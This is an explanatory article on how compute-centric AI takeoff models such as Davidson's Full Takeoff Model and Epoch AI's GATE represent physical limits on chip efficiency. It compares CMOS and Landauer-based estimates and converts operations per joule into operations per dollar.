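# Hardware efficiency ceilings in compute-based models of AI takeoff

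## What a hardware ceiling does in a takeoff model

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human intellectual work to doing all of it. Some forecasters estimate the length of that period from growth in computing power, because AI systems have generally become more capable as developers used more computation to train them. These forecasters predict how much computation the largest AI projects will use in each future year and what share of human work AI can do with that much. Computation grows partly because projects spend more money and partly because better chips perform more operations per dollar. Chips cannot improve forever, since physics limits how little energy an operation can use. Takeoff models represent this limit with a hardware ceiling, which is the highest efficiency that chips can reach.

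### Takeoff speed and effective compute

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could finish adapting within a year, and that the world has enough chips to run as many copies of the AI as the tasks require. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

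Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. *GATE* (2025), which describes a model of AI and the economy by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as an example. The H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 in a year, and costs roughly $30,000, so each dollar buys about 10^18 FLOP per year. That last figure is the chip's hardware efficiency, written H. Davidson counts all the FLOP that a dollar buys over a chip's life, so a chip that lasts two years is twice as efficient by his measure as by Epoch's. Because these quantities are so large, modellers compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten and four OOMs are a factor of 10,000.

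Effective compute multiplies physical computation by the efficiency of the software, because better algorithms let developers train an equally good system with fewer operations. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software of 2020. The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, which Davidson calls AGI (artificial general intelligence), than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 4 OOMs, from 10^32 to 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, though he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence is thin. Comparisons of brain sizes among people and animals suggest a gap of about 2 OOMs, and comparisons of AI systems of different sizes suggest about 5.

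If the gap is a distance, takeoff time is roughly that distance divided by the speed of crossing it. The speed follows from an identity:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* has a worked example with a gap of 6 OOMs, in which spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%. These are continuous rates, so effective compute grows at 110% a year, and closing the millionfold gap takes ln(10^6) / 1.1 = 12.6 years.

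A ceiling limits only the middle factor, FLOP per dollar. (The arithmetic in this paragraph is an addition to Davidson's.) In 12.6 years, growth of 40% makes FLOP per dollar about 150 times larger, a gain of 2.2 OOMs. Suppose that chips have just 1 OOM of headroom, so they can become only ten times more efficient than they are now, and that growth continues at 40% until it reaches this ceiling and then stops (a hard cap). Hardware progress ends after 5.8 years. From then on, effective compute grows at 70% instead of 110%, and the whole crossing takes about 16 years instead of 12.6. With more than 2.2 OOMs of headroom, the same cap would not change the crossing time.

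Hardware plays a smaller role at more recent growth rates. *Takeoff speeds update* re-runs Davidson's model with newer trend data from Epoch AI, and effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of only 1.35 to 1.6 a year. Simple arithmetic from the published rates shows that crossing a gap of 4 OOMs would take under four years and use up between 0.5 and 0.8 OOMs of hardware headroom. The ceiling is still worth modelling because AI may change these trends. If takeoff only continued them, a modeller could probably leave the ceiling out.

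### How AI makes its own computation cheaper

Chip design is largely cognitive work, so AI capable of such work can do some of it, which creates a feedback loop. A larger training run produces AI that can take over more of the tasks in chip research. Research then moves faster, each dollar buys more FLOP, and the next training run can be larger on the same budget. In Davidson's simple estimate of the effect, if AI takes over half of the tasks in a research field, human researchers can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles the field's annual progress in the short run. There are similar loops in software research and in the wider economy, where automation raises output and therefore the money available for chips.

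One limit on the loop's speed is equipment, which some research tasks need and neither people nor AI can replace by thinking harder. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI without any additional equipment would speed up hardware research by at most about a hundredfold. This kind of limit restricts the pace of research but doesn't cap how good chips eventually become.

In the central scenario of *Takeoff speeds update*, hardware efficiency rises by about 4 OOMs in the two years around full automation. Biological Anchors, the earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra that Davidson extended, had FLOP per dollar doubling every 2.5 years up to a maximum, a pace at which 4 OOMs would take 33 years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that one of Davidson's two major changes to Cotra's framework was to replace this steady exponential growth with progress that depends on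 research spending. As a result, physical limits that had seemed decades away can matter during takeoff.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* separates this chip technology loop from a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more chips. A limit on hardware efficiency stops the technology loop, but factories can keep making chips of the best possible design.

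### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) to estimate takeoff speed. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and made a website where anyone can change the inputs, as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three production functions, formulas that turn labour, capital and effective compute into output. One is for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. In each time step, the program calculates the size of the largest training run from the identity above, looks up the share of tasks that AI can then automate, and uses the result to update software, hardware and spending for the next step. The model outputs a path for each of these quantities and for GDP, and these paths give a date for full automation and a takeoff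 speed. Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, and the median takeoff lasted about three years.

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, came out in 2025. Ege Erdil began the project at Epoch AI, and it addresses the broader question of how AI automation would affect the economy. One module converts investment into effective compute, another converts effective compute into automated tasks, and a third calculates the effect on economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Davidson had to assume how quickly investment would rise once the world "woke up" to AI, and he calls those assumptions hacky. In GATE, an imaginary planner instead chooses investment to give a typical household the best path of consumption over time. Its outputs include economic growth, consumption, investment, the division of compute between training and running AI, and the share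 of tasks automated by AI. In the documentation, Epoch AI describes these outputs as forecasts conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts. It considers the numbers much less reliable than the broad patterns.

In the FTM, AI speeds up chip research by doing research tasks directly. In GATE, money is the only research input, whether it pays for engineers or AI, and automation speeds up chip research by making the economy richer. GATE also applies better hardware only to newly bought chips, while better software improves the whole existing stock.

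### The research law

Both models need a rule that turns research into better chips, and both take it from the economics of innovation. GATE's version, before any ceiling, is

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how strongly research spending affects the growth rate. Epoch's default is 0.14, so doubling annual spending raises the growth rate by only about 10%. The value is low because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts, and because some of the extra money goes into higher prices. In the term H^(−φ), φ (phi) determines how much harder good ideas become to find as chips improve; if φ were negative, each advance would make the next one easier. The constant θ (theta) is set so that the result matches the present growth rate of H, which Epoch puts at 27.5% a year.

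In Davidson's version, each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. The figure comes from graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, when cumulative spending grew at 5.4% a year and FLOP per dollar at 28%. Epoch adopted 5.2 as the ratio of λ to φ, which makes φ about 0.027. Davidson's own φ follows the textbook convention and corresponds to one minus GATE's φ. In Davidson's data for hardware in general, the number of doublings fell from 7.1 in 1970–2008 to 4.3 in 2008–2018, and he notes that the law accounts for only part of the slowdown in chip progress over those decades.

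A φ of 0.027 is a very weak brake. The calculations that follow use Epoch's default values but are not Epoch's. If research spending stays constant, a tenfold improvement in H lowers its growth rate by 6%, from 27.5% to just under 26%. Solving the law for constant spending gives

H(t) = H(0) × (1 + φ × g × t)^(1/φ)

where g is the initial growth rate and t the time in years. H is 5.1 OOMs higher after 50 years and 8.9 OOMs higher after 100, when it is still growing at 16% a year. A larger φ would slow the climb without ending it, because H^(−φ) gets smaller as H rises but never reaches zero. Any level of efficiency, however absurd, is only a matter of time.

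A crude way to model the feedback loop is to let research spending rise in proportion to H. The growth rate then varies with H^(λ−φ), and since λ is larger than φ, every improvement speeds up the next. In this model, chips become a trillion times more efficient after about 31 years and infinitely efficient after 32. Forethought points out that progress goes to infinity in simplified models of an intelligence explosion, while real progress would have to level off. Epoch's *GATE* paper calls the lack of ceilings "a major shortcoming" of the simple law, and both GATE and the FTM include a correction.

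### Four choices

A modeller who makes that correction must first choose which quantity to cap. The law is about operations per dollar, but physical limits apply more naturally to energy efficiency, the number of operations per joule. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu studied energy efficiency in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (CMOS is the transistor technology of almost all present chips). A modeller can cap energy efficiency and convert the result into dollars, or cap operations per dollar directly, based on trends in transistor size and price.

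The modeler then sets a value for the cap, H max. This value and the efficiency of present chips determine the headroom, which is how many more OOMs of improvement the model allows.

Two models with the same H max can have quite different growth rates in the years before they reach it, depending on whether the cap is hard or smooth. Under a hard cap, as in the example with 1 OOM of headroom, growth continues at full speed and then stops. A smooth cap slows growth progressively. Davidson makes research less and less productive as FLOP per dollar nears the limit, while Epoch multiplies the law's growth rate by a damping factor that falls from 1 to 0 as headroom runs out.

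A cap on hardware efficiency does not limit total computation, since a buyer with enough money can always buy more of the best possible chips. Those chips need power and give off heat, so a modeller may also want to cap the world's total computation. Epoch does this in GATE with a separate bound on the number of FLOP the world can perform in a year.

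## Estimating the physical limit in operations per joule

Work on AI takeoff draws on two estimates of how energy-efficient chips could become. Ho and colleagues studied CMOS chips and estimated a limit of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision. Forethought started from thermodynamics and estimated a limit of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule at 8-bit precision for any computer that discards information as it works. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16-bit precision. Multiplying longer numbers takes more circuitry and therefore more energy, so comparing these figures without first converting them to the same precision can produce an error of more than an order of magnitude.

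### Energy per operation in a CMOS chip

A CMOS chip represents bits by electric charge. To change a bit, it charges or discharges a transistor and the wire that carries the signal onward, and in ordinary chips nearly all the energy stored in that charge turns into heat. Ho and colleagues therefore write the energy of one operation as the sum of a transistor term and a wire term:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

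Q_S is the heat released each time a transistor switches, and N_T is the number of switches per operation. In the wire term, C_L is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average wire length, N is the number of wires charged per operation, and V is the supply voltage. The efficiency in FLOP per joule is 1/E.

The formula omits leakage, the small current that passes through transistors even when they are idle. Ho and colleagues conclude that leakage is negligible as long as supply voltages stay high enough. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as older flat designs did, the chip would waste 520 watts, but the same calculation for transistors with a raised fin gives about a hundredth of a watt.

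The estimate uses a range for each input, covering values that the best possible CMOS chip might reach. The lower bound on switches is 30, because a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers needs about 300 transistors, and typically about one in ten switches in a given cycle. The upper bound of 3,000 assumes that control logic raises the number of transistors tenfold and that all of them switch. The H100 has a similar overhead. It has 148,000 transistors per 16-bit operation, and if a third of them are used for 16-bit operations, that is roughly ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. Every switch charges at least one wire, so the number of wires has the same range.

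The heat per switch starts at about ten times the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit, because a transistor storing a bit with only that minimum energy would be unreliable. Wire capacitance has barely changed in 15 years of industry data, so a tenfold improvement is at the optimistic end of the range. Wire length is now about 240 nanometres per transistor and scales with transistor spacing. Supply voltage is now about 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor's "on" and "off" currents differ only fourfold, and Ho and colleagues judge that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the gain.

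| Input | Range at the limit | Resulting spread in energy |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, and wires, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 2.0 OOMs |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 1.6 OOMs (it enters squared) |
| Heat per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.5 OOMs |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | 1.2 OOMs |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F/m | 1.0 OOM |

Ho and colleagues combined the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every input, computes the efficiency and repeats this many times. Each input was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. They also allowed for an unknown degree of correlation between the inputs, which widened the distribution. The results have a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule and a standard deviation of 0.7 OOMs, so about two thirds of them should lie between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16.

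Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about the number of switches. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, treats the inputs as independent and uses the same count for transistors and wires. It reproduces the spread of 0.7 OOMs, with about 70% of the variance coming from the count, 11% from voltage and 9% from heat per switch. The main uncertainty is therefore about design, specifically how much circuitry a useful chip needs around its multipliers. Specialised chips reduce this overhead by sharing control logic among many arithmetic units, but they are useful for fewer tasks.

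Setting every input to the middle of its range (again, a calculation not in the paper) gives 1.9 × 10^16 FLOP per joule for transistors alone, 1.8 × 10^16 for wires alone and 9 × 10^15 for both together. The simulated mean is about half the combined figure, because in each draw the larger of the two uncertain energy terms makes up most of the total.

The same check finds an error in the published table of inputs. The table lists the range for wires alone as 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule, which matches the inputs only if voltage is not squared. With voltage squared, the range is 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. The error doesn't seem to have affected the headline result, because without the square the midpoint would be 3.6 × 10^15 and the simulated mean would have to be below it, but the published mean is above it.

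To convert the result to 16-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues assume that energy grows with the square of precision, as the number of steps does in long multiplication. These numbers are four times as long, so they need 16 times the energy, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that losing information has an unavoidable cost in heat. If a computer overwrites a bit with 0, its new state no longer reveals whether the bit used to be 0 or 1. The computer now has fewer possible states, so its entropy has fallen, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of its surroundings must rise at least as much. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, give the general rule: a step that takes n equally likely states to m equally likely states releases at least kT ln(n/m) of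 heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. Erasing one bit takes two states to one, so at a room temperature of 300 kelvin the minimum is

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

One joule therefore pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures, which Forethought rounds to 3 × 10^20. An experiment confirmed the principle in 2012, according to Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*. (Ho and colleagues give the minimum as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2. The difference is much smaller than the margin they add for reliability.)

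Forethought estimates that an 8-bit operation erases 8 bits, because it takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one. It adds a little for intermediate results and rounds to 10 bits per operation, which gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. The initial figure of 8 is consistent with Landauer's principle, since reducing 2^16 possible inputs to 2^8 equally likely outputs dissipates at least 8 × kT ln 2.

That rule gives the minimum for the operation as a whole, but real chips carry out an operation through many small gates. *Thermodynamics of computing with circuits* (Wolpert and Kolchinsky, 2018) shows that working gate by gate generally releases more heat. Suppose two gates each erase one bit, and the two bits always have the same value. Together they hold only one bit of information, so a process that handled them jointly could erase both while releasing only kT ln 2 of heat. Two separate gates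 cannot use this correlation and release twice as much. Gates also waste energy when they receive a different mix of 0s and 1s from the one they were designed for. The heat released also depends on how the gates are arranged. Condon and colleagues prove that the irrecoverable heat from combining n bits with AND gates stays bounded as n grows if the gates form a chain, but grows at least in proportion to n if they form a tree, which is much faster.

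Gate counts suggest how far 10 erasures might be from a realistic number. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (Hamerly et al., 2018) compares five common designs for integer multipliers, assigning an energy of kT ln 2 to every gate. At 8 bits the designs need between 33 and 384 gates. Replacing Forethought's 10 with these counts lowers the limit to between 10^19 and 9 × 10^17 FLOP per joule, a reduction of 0.5 to 1.6 OOMs. The counts are only a guide, because an 8-bit floating-point number has fewer digits to multiply than an 8-bit integer but needs extra circuitry for its exponent. Gate counts also grow much faster with precision than the number of lost bits does. At 32 bits, the design with the fewest gates needs 1,077, while counting inputs and outputs would suggest little more than 32 erasures.

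Ten erasures per operation is therefore a reasonable figure for a thermodynamic bound but an optimistic forecast for any machine built from logic gates. Forethought describes the number as a rough estimate.

### Why the two limits are so far apart

At 8 bits, the CMOS estimate becomes 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, about 30,000 times lower than the Landauer figure before rounding. Four factors account for the gap. This breakdown is not Ho and colleagues' own, but it uses the midpoints of the ranges in their model. Switching a transistor releases about 60 times the minimum heat of erasing a bit. An 8-bit operation takes about 1,200 switches in the CMOS estimate and 10 erasures in the Landauer one, a factor of 120. Charging the wires doubles the energy, and averaging over uncertain inputs accounts for another factor of two.

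Some of these factors apply only to CMOS, which Ho and colleagues define narrowly as digital chips that represent bits by charge, lose most of the energy at each switch and keep memory separate from logic. A device that worked differently could produce less heat per switch or avoid much of the wiring, but Landauer's limit would still apply if it erased information. The definition excludes analogue chips, optical connections, carbon nanotube wires and chips that compute inside their memory, so a breakthrough in any of these could exceed the CMOS estimate without contradicting it.

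Forethought uses both limits. It takes Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency can improve about 200 times, or about 2 OOMs, within the current paradigm. It also calculates that the Landauer limit is 6.5 OOMs away, which it rounds down to about 6. Using the 2 OOM ceiling in a takeoff model assumes that AI researchers won't find a successor to CMOS in time, while the 6 OOM ceiling assumes they will find one that nearly reaches the Landauer limit.

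### Present chips at matched precision

The figure of "about 200 times" is the 16-bit estimate, 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, divided by the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. The H100 performs about 10^15 dense 16-bit FLOP per second ("dense" means that the chip doesn't skip zeros) and draws 700 watts. Ho and colleagues get 207, or 2.3 OOMs, and infer a 50% chance that progress stops before that point. With a spread of 0.7 OOMs either way, the headroom is between about 40 and 1,000 times, close to the 50 to 1,000 in their summary.

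The comparison is sound because the numerator and denominator have the same precision, but the result depends on which precision is used. Under the formula, the limit is 16 times higher at 4 bits than at 16 bits. Actual chips gain less. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The B200, which data centres began installing in large numbers in 2025, draws up to 1,000 watts. Its speed also doubles each time the precision halves, from 2.25 × 10^15 dense operations per second at 16 bits to 4.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 9 × 10^15 at 4 bits. The table compares Ho and colleagues' estimate, adjusted for precision using their scaling rule, with these chips' FLOP per joule at peak speed and full power.

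| Precision | CMOS estimate | H100 | B200 | Headroom above the B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 130 times (2.1 OOMs) |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 260 times (2.4 OOMs) |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | no 4-bit mode | 9 × 10^12 | 520 times (2.7 OOMs) |

A modeller who expects AI to keep moving to lower precision should therefore use a slightly larger headroom than 2 OOMs. Comparing the 4-bit limit with 16-bit performance is the serious mistake. For the H100, this gives a headroom of more than 3,000 times, or 3.5 OOMs. GATE mixes precisions in a related way.

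Forethought's baseline is harder to check, because it puts today's efficiency at about 10^13 FLOP per joule without naming a chip or a precision. The B200 comes close to that figure at 4 bits, but Forethought's limit is for 8 bits, where the B200 achieves less than half of 10^13 FLOP per joule. Using the B200's 8-bit efficiency as the baseline raises the headroom from 6.5 to 6.8 OOMs. The uncertainty about erasures matters more, since 33 to 384 erasures per operation would reduce the headroom to between 5.2 and 6.3 OOMs. If a successor to CMOS also had to use ten to a hundred times the minimum energy per bit to be reliable, as Ho and colleagues expect of transistors, between 3 and 5 OOMs would remain.

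Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics chips. At that pace, reaching even the nearer limit, 2.1 to 2.7 OOMs away, would take 19 to 24 years. Progress in manufacturing alone is slower. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) describes an experimental sub-1-nanometre IBM process that is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the 2-nanometre chip the company presented in 2021. That is a gain of at most 0.23 OOMs in five years, compared with 0.56 on the historical trend, so chip design and lower precision would have to supply the rest.

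### The cost of moving data

Many chip engineers would object to basing the limit on arithmetic alone. Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them, often from memory outside the processor, and fetching can use far more energy than multiplying. By Ho and colleagues' own present-day figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), sending a single bit across the chip takes 600, and reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Reading one 16-bit number from memory thus uses as much energy as some 530 operations. Markov similarly wrote in 2014 that chips used more energy for communication than for computation, and that 50 to 80% of gates in high-performance designs were repeaters, which only pass signals along wires.

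The CMOS model includes part of this energy. Earlier estimates of the limits mostly neglected wires, but in this model the wire term is as large as the transistor term at the midpoint of the ranges. However, it counts only about one short wire per switching transistor. Ho and colleagues primarily consider wires inside the arithmetic unit and treat them as representative, which suits an upper bound on efficiency. They inferred today's average wire length from the H100's total power consumption, so that figure implicitly includes longer connections. For the future, they assume that wire length shrinks along with the transistors. This may well hold for wires between neighbouring transistors, but smaller transistors don't by themselves shorten the distance across a chip or out to memory.

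The energy spent reading memory matters less the more often a chip reuses each number it fetches. The following estimate is not from the paper. At 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, a 4-bit operation takes 0.21 femtojoules, while reading a 4-bit number from today's memory takes 20,000 femtojoules, as much as about 94,000 operations. Most of the work in training AI is multiplying large matrices, which allows a lot of reuse. To multiply two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns each, the chip performs 2 × 10^12 operations on 2 × 10^8 numbers, or 10,000 operations per number. Even if the chip reads every number only once, memory adds 2 femtojoules to each operation, nearly ten times the energy of the arithmetic. This limits efficiency to about 4.5 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, which is 50 times better than the B200 instead of 520 times.

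So the objection could remove about 1 OOM of headroom in this example, and more for work that reuses data less. It would remove less if reading memory also took less energy. That will probably happen to some extent, since engineers can place memory closer to the processor or stack it on top. The CMOS estimate is best understood as the limit for arithmetic on a chip whose memory improves about as fast as its logic.

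Optical hardware has the same difficulty. Hamerly and colleagues designed a neural network that multiplies numbers with light and could in theory use less energy than Landauer's limit allows for digital gates. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) explains that this is possible because the basic optical operation is reversible and so erases no information. But electronic circuits have to supply the network's weights, which takes an estimated 1 femtojoule per multiply-add operation. That alone would limit the system to about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, within the range of the CMOS estimate, although the designers believe that existing technology could do somewhat better.

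### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to computers that erase information. A reversible computer would keep enough information at every step to run backward, which Quanta Magazine (2025) describes as never deleting data. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation could be done this way. The machine records its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the computation in reverse to clear the record without erasing information. This requires extra memory and time. In Bennett's original method, as Condon and colleagues note, the memory needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps, and later methods save memory by taking more steps.

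Reversible logic saves energy only in circuits that recover their electric charge. An ordinary gate connects a wire abruptly to the full supply voltage and loses ½CV² of energy in doing so, however slowly its input changes. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually and later lets the charge flow back into the supply. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss as

E = (RC/T) × CV²

where R is the resistance of the path and T, in this formula, the duration of the ramp. The formula holds when T is much longer than RC. With a ramp 100 times as long as RC, the circuit loses a fiftieth of what an ordinary gate does. Doubling the duration halves the loss, so the designer trades speed for energy one for one. The trade doesn't continue indefinitely, because leakage adds up over a longer cycle and some losses don't depend on speed at all.

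Landauer's limit aside, adiabatic circuits need reversible logic to recover the charge on their gates. A gate can return its charge only along a conducting path, and Thornton points out that no such path exists unless the circuit first reverses the computation that set the gate's state. A circuit that erases the state instead loses the full switching energy, which in present CMOS is about six orders of magnitude above kT ln 2. Reversible logic could therefore save energy long before chips approach the thermodynamic minimum. It would raise the CMOS ceiling as well as Landauer's, because Ho and colleagues assume that transistors lose their stored energy at every switch.

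A practical reversible chip would need roughly twice as many transistors as an ordinary one, since most adiabatic designs carry every signal as a pair. It would also need extra steps to reverse its intermediate results, several synchronized power supplies whose voltages rise and fall slowly, and design software that barely exists. Thornton expects the approach to suit repetitive work, such as the arithmetic inside accelerators, better than general-purpose computing.

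The power supply may be the hardest part. In each cycle it has to deliver about as much energy as an ordinary chip would use, then recover most of it with very little loss. DeBenedictis (2026) reports in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* that about a dozen research programmes have built adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many worked as expected, but none reached a commercially useful scale, which DeBenedictis attributes mainly to losses in the inductors that store the returned energy. The paper proposes a superconducting inductor that stores more energy in a given area. One layer of these would be enough for a small chip that controls quantum computers and uses at most 165 milliwatts, but converting a B200 would take hundreds of layers.

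The most advanced test chip so far is Ice River, from the London company Vaire Computing. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in a 2025 test it used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. DeBenedictis, whose own company also works on the technology, told the magazine that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that, compared with an ordinary circuit, the chip cut energy use by a factor of 1.77 in a simple array of capacitors and by 1.41 in an adder, where simulations had predicted a factor of 2. The adder result is more relevant and amounts to 0.15 OOMs. Ice River uses an old 22-nanometre process and runs at 500 megahertz, less than a third of the H100's clock speed. Vaire told the trade publication eeNews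 Europe that it had kept the logic simple to concentrate on the power supply.

Other experiments have come closer to the thermodynamic minimum, but under conditions that are hard to use. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that switches at -269°C using an estimated five times the minimum energy. The minimum is about 70 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would release about 70 joules of heat at room temperature for each joule it removed from the chip, which cancels the advantage, and real refrigerators are much less efficient.

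FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates that reversible chips could improve efficiency by up to 4,000 times, or 3.6 OOMs. It also reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. A takeoff modeller could include this gain as a possibility for the period when AI is doing much of the research, but no hardware built by 2026 has shown more than a small fraction of it. The gain would be in operations per joule, and operations per dollar could even fall, because adiabatic chips save energy by running slowly and a buyer would need more of them to do the same work in the same time.

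## Converting operations per joule into operations per dollar

Takeoff models use operations per dollar, so a modeller who starts from a limit on operations per joule has to convert it, usually with the price of electricity. Even if chips were free, their owner would still have to pay for power. Multiplying the maximum operations per joule by the maximum joules per dollar therefore gives an upper limit on operations per dollar.

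Epoch AI set GATE's ceiling this way, at 5 OOMs above the H100. Forethought used the same study of CMOS chips but found only about 2 OOMs of headroom, measured in operations per joule. GATE's other 3 OOMs come from assumptions about numerical precision, the price of electricity and the cost of chips.

### GATE's calculation

The derivation in *GATE* begins with 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision, the figure that Ho and colleagues obtained by adding up the heat from transistors and wires. Epoch then assumes that electricity can fall from today's $0.10 per kilowatt-hour to $0.01. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 × 10^6 joules, so at the lower price a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules:

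5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule × 3.6 × 10^8 joules per dollar = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP per dollar

Epoch rounds this to 10^24. Hardware efficiency in GATE is a yearly figure, so the last step spreads the total over the time that a chip stays in use, which Epoch takes to be ten years:

10^24 FLOP per dollar ÷ 10 years = 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar

The default value of H max is 10^23. The default starting value is 10^18, based on the H100. Epoch gives that chip's price as $30,000 in one place and $40,000 in another, which makes the starting value 1.05 × 10^18 or 7.9 × 10^17, and both round to 10^18. The defaults leave 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of headroom. Users can set the ceiling anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25, which changes the headroom to between 3 and 7 OOMs.

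The table splits GATE's headroom into its sources, assuming an H100 costs $30,000. Epoch did not produce this split or the recalculations in the rest of the section.

| Source of headroom | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Better energy efficiency, with start and limit both at 16 bits | 210 | 2.3 |
| Counting 16-bit operations at the start and 4-bit operations at the limit | 16 | 1.2 |
| Electricity at $0.01 per kilowatt-hour instead of $0.10 | 10 | 1.0 |
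| Counting the chip's price at the start and only its electricity at the limit | 4.9 | 0.7 |

The four factors add up to 5.2 OOMs, and Epoch's rounding brings the total down to 5. The first row is Forethought's 2 OOMs.

### The ceiling in the Full Takeoff Model

Epoch describes its method as "the same procedure proposed in Davidson (2023)", so the FTM's ceiling presumably also depends on energy efficiency and the price of energy. In *Takeoff speeds report*, however, Davidson says that a detailed study of the limits of the current type of chip is beyond the report's scope, and he extrapolates from the past relationship between research spending and results. He thinks it is plausible, but not obvious, that such a study would have lowered his forecast, partly because a new type of chip might improve faster than the current one.

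The FTM's value for the ceiling does not appear in that discussion, in the overview in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, or in Epoch's derivation for GATE. The public code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, loads its inputs from a separate spreadsheet, which holds aggressive, best-guess and conservative values for each parameter. The FTM's value therefore remains unconfirmed, and any figure for it given alongside GATE's would be a guess.

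A comparison would also have to account for units, since Davidson's FLOP per dollar covers a chip's whole life. Some of the price data behind his estimates are based on a two-year life. In his units, GATE's ceiling is 10^24 FLOP per dollar if chips last the ten years that Epoch assumes, but 2 × 10^23 if they last two. Copying a ceiling from one model into the other without checking the assumed lifetime could therefore introduce an error of a factor of five or ten.

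### Matching the precision

Epoch's multiplication uses the 4-bit CMOS limit, but the starting value comes from the H100's 16-bit speed. Using the 16-bit limit instead gives

3 × 10^14 × 3.6 × 10^8 ÷ 10 = 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP per year per dollar

and the headroom shrinks from 5 OOMs to 4.

The alternative is to keep the 4-bit ceiling and start from a chip that can do 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B200 performs 9 × 10^15 such operations per second, or 2.8 × 10^23 in a year. Its price depends on the buyer and the contract. At an assumed $40,000, the higher of Epoch's two prices for the H100, a dollar buys 7 × 10^18 FLOP per year, which is 4.1 OOMs below the ceiling of 10^23. At twice that price, the gap would be 4.4 OOMs. Matching the precision therefore removes somewhat less than 1 OOM with this approach and slightly more than 1 with the other.

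One argument for leaving the mismatch in is that chips have moved to shorter number formats, and a developer who switches from 16 bits to 4 gets more operations for the same money. On this view, the extra 1.2 OOMs are one of the ways hardware will improve after the H100.

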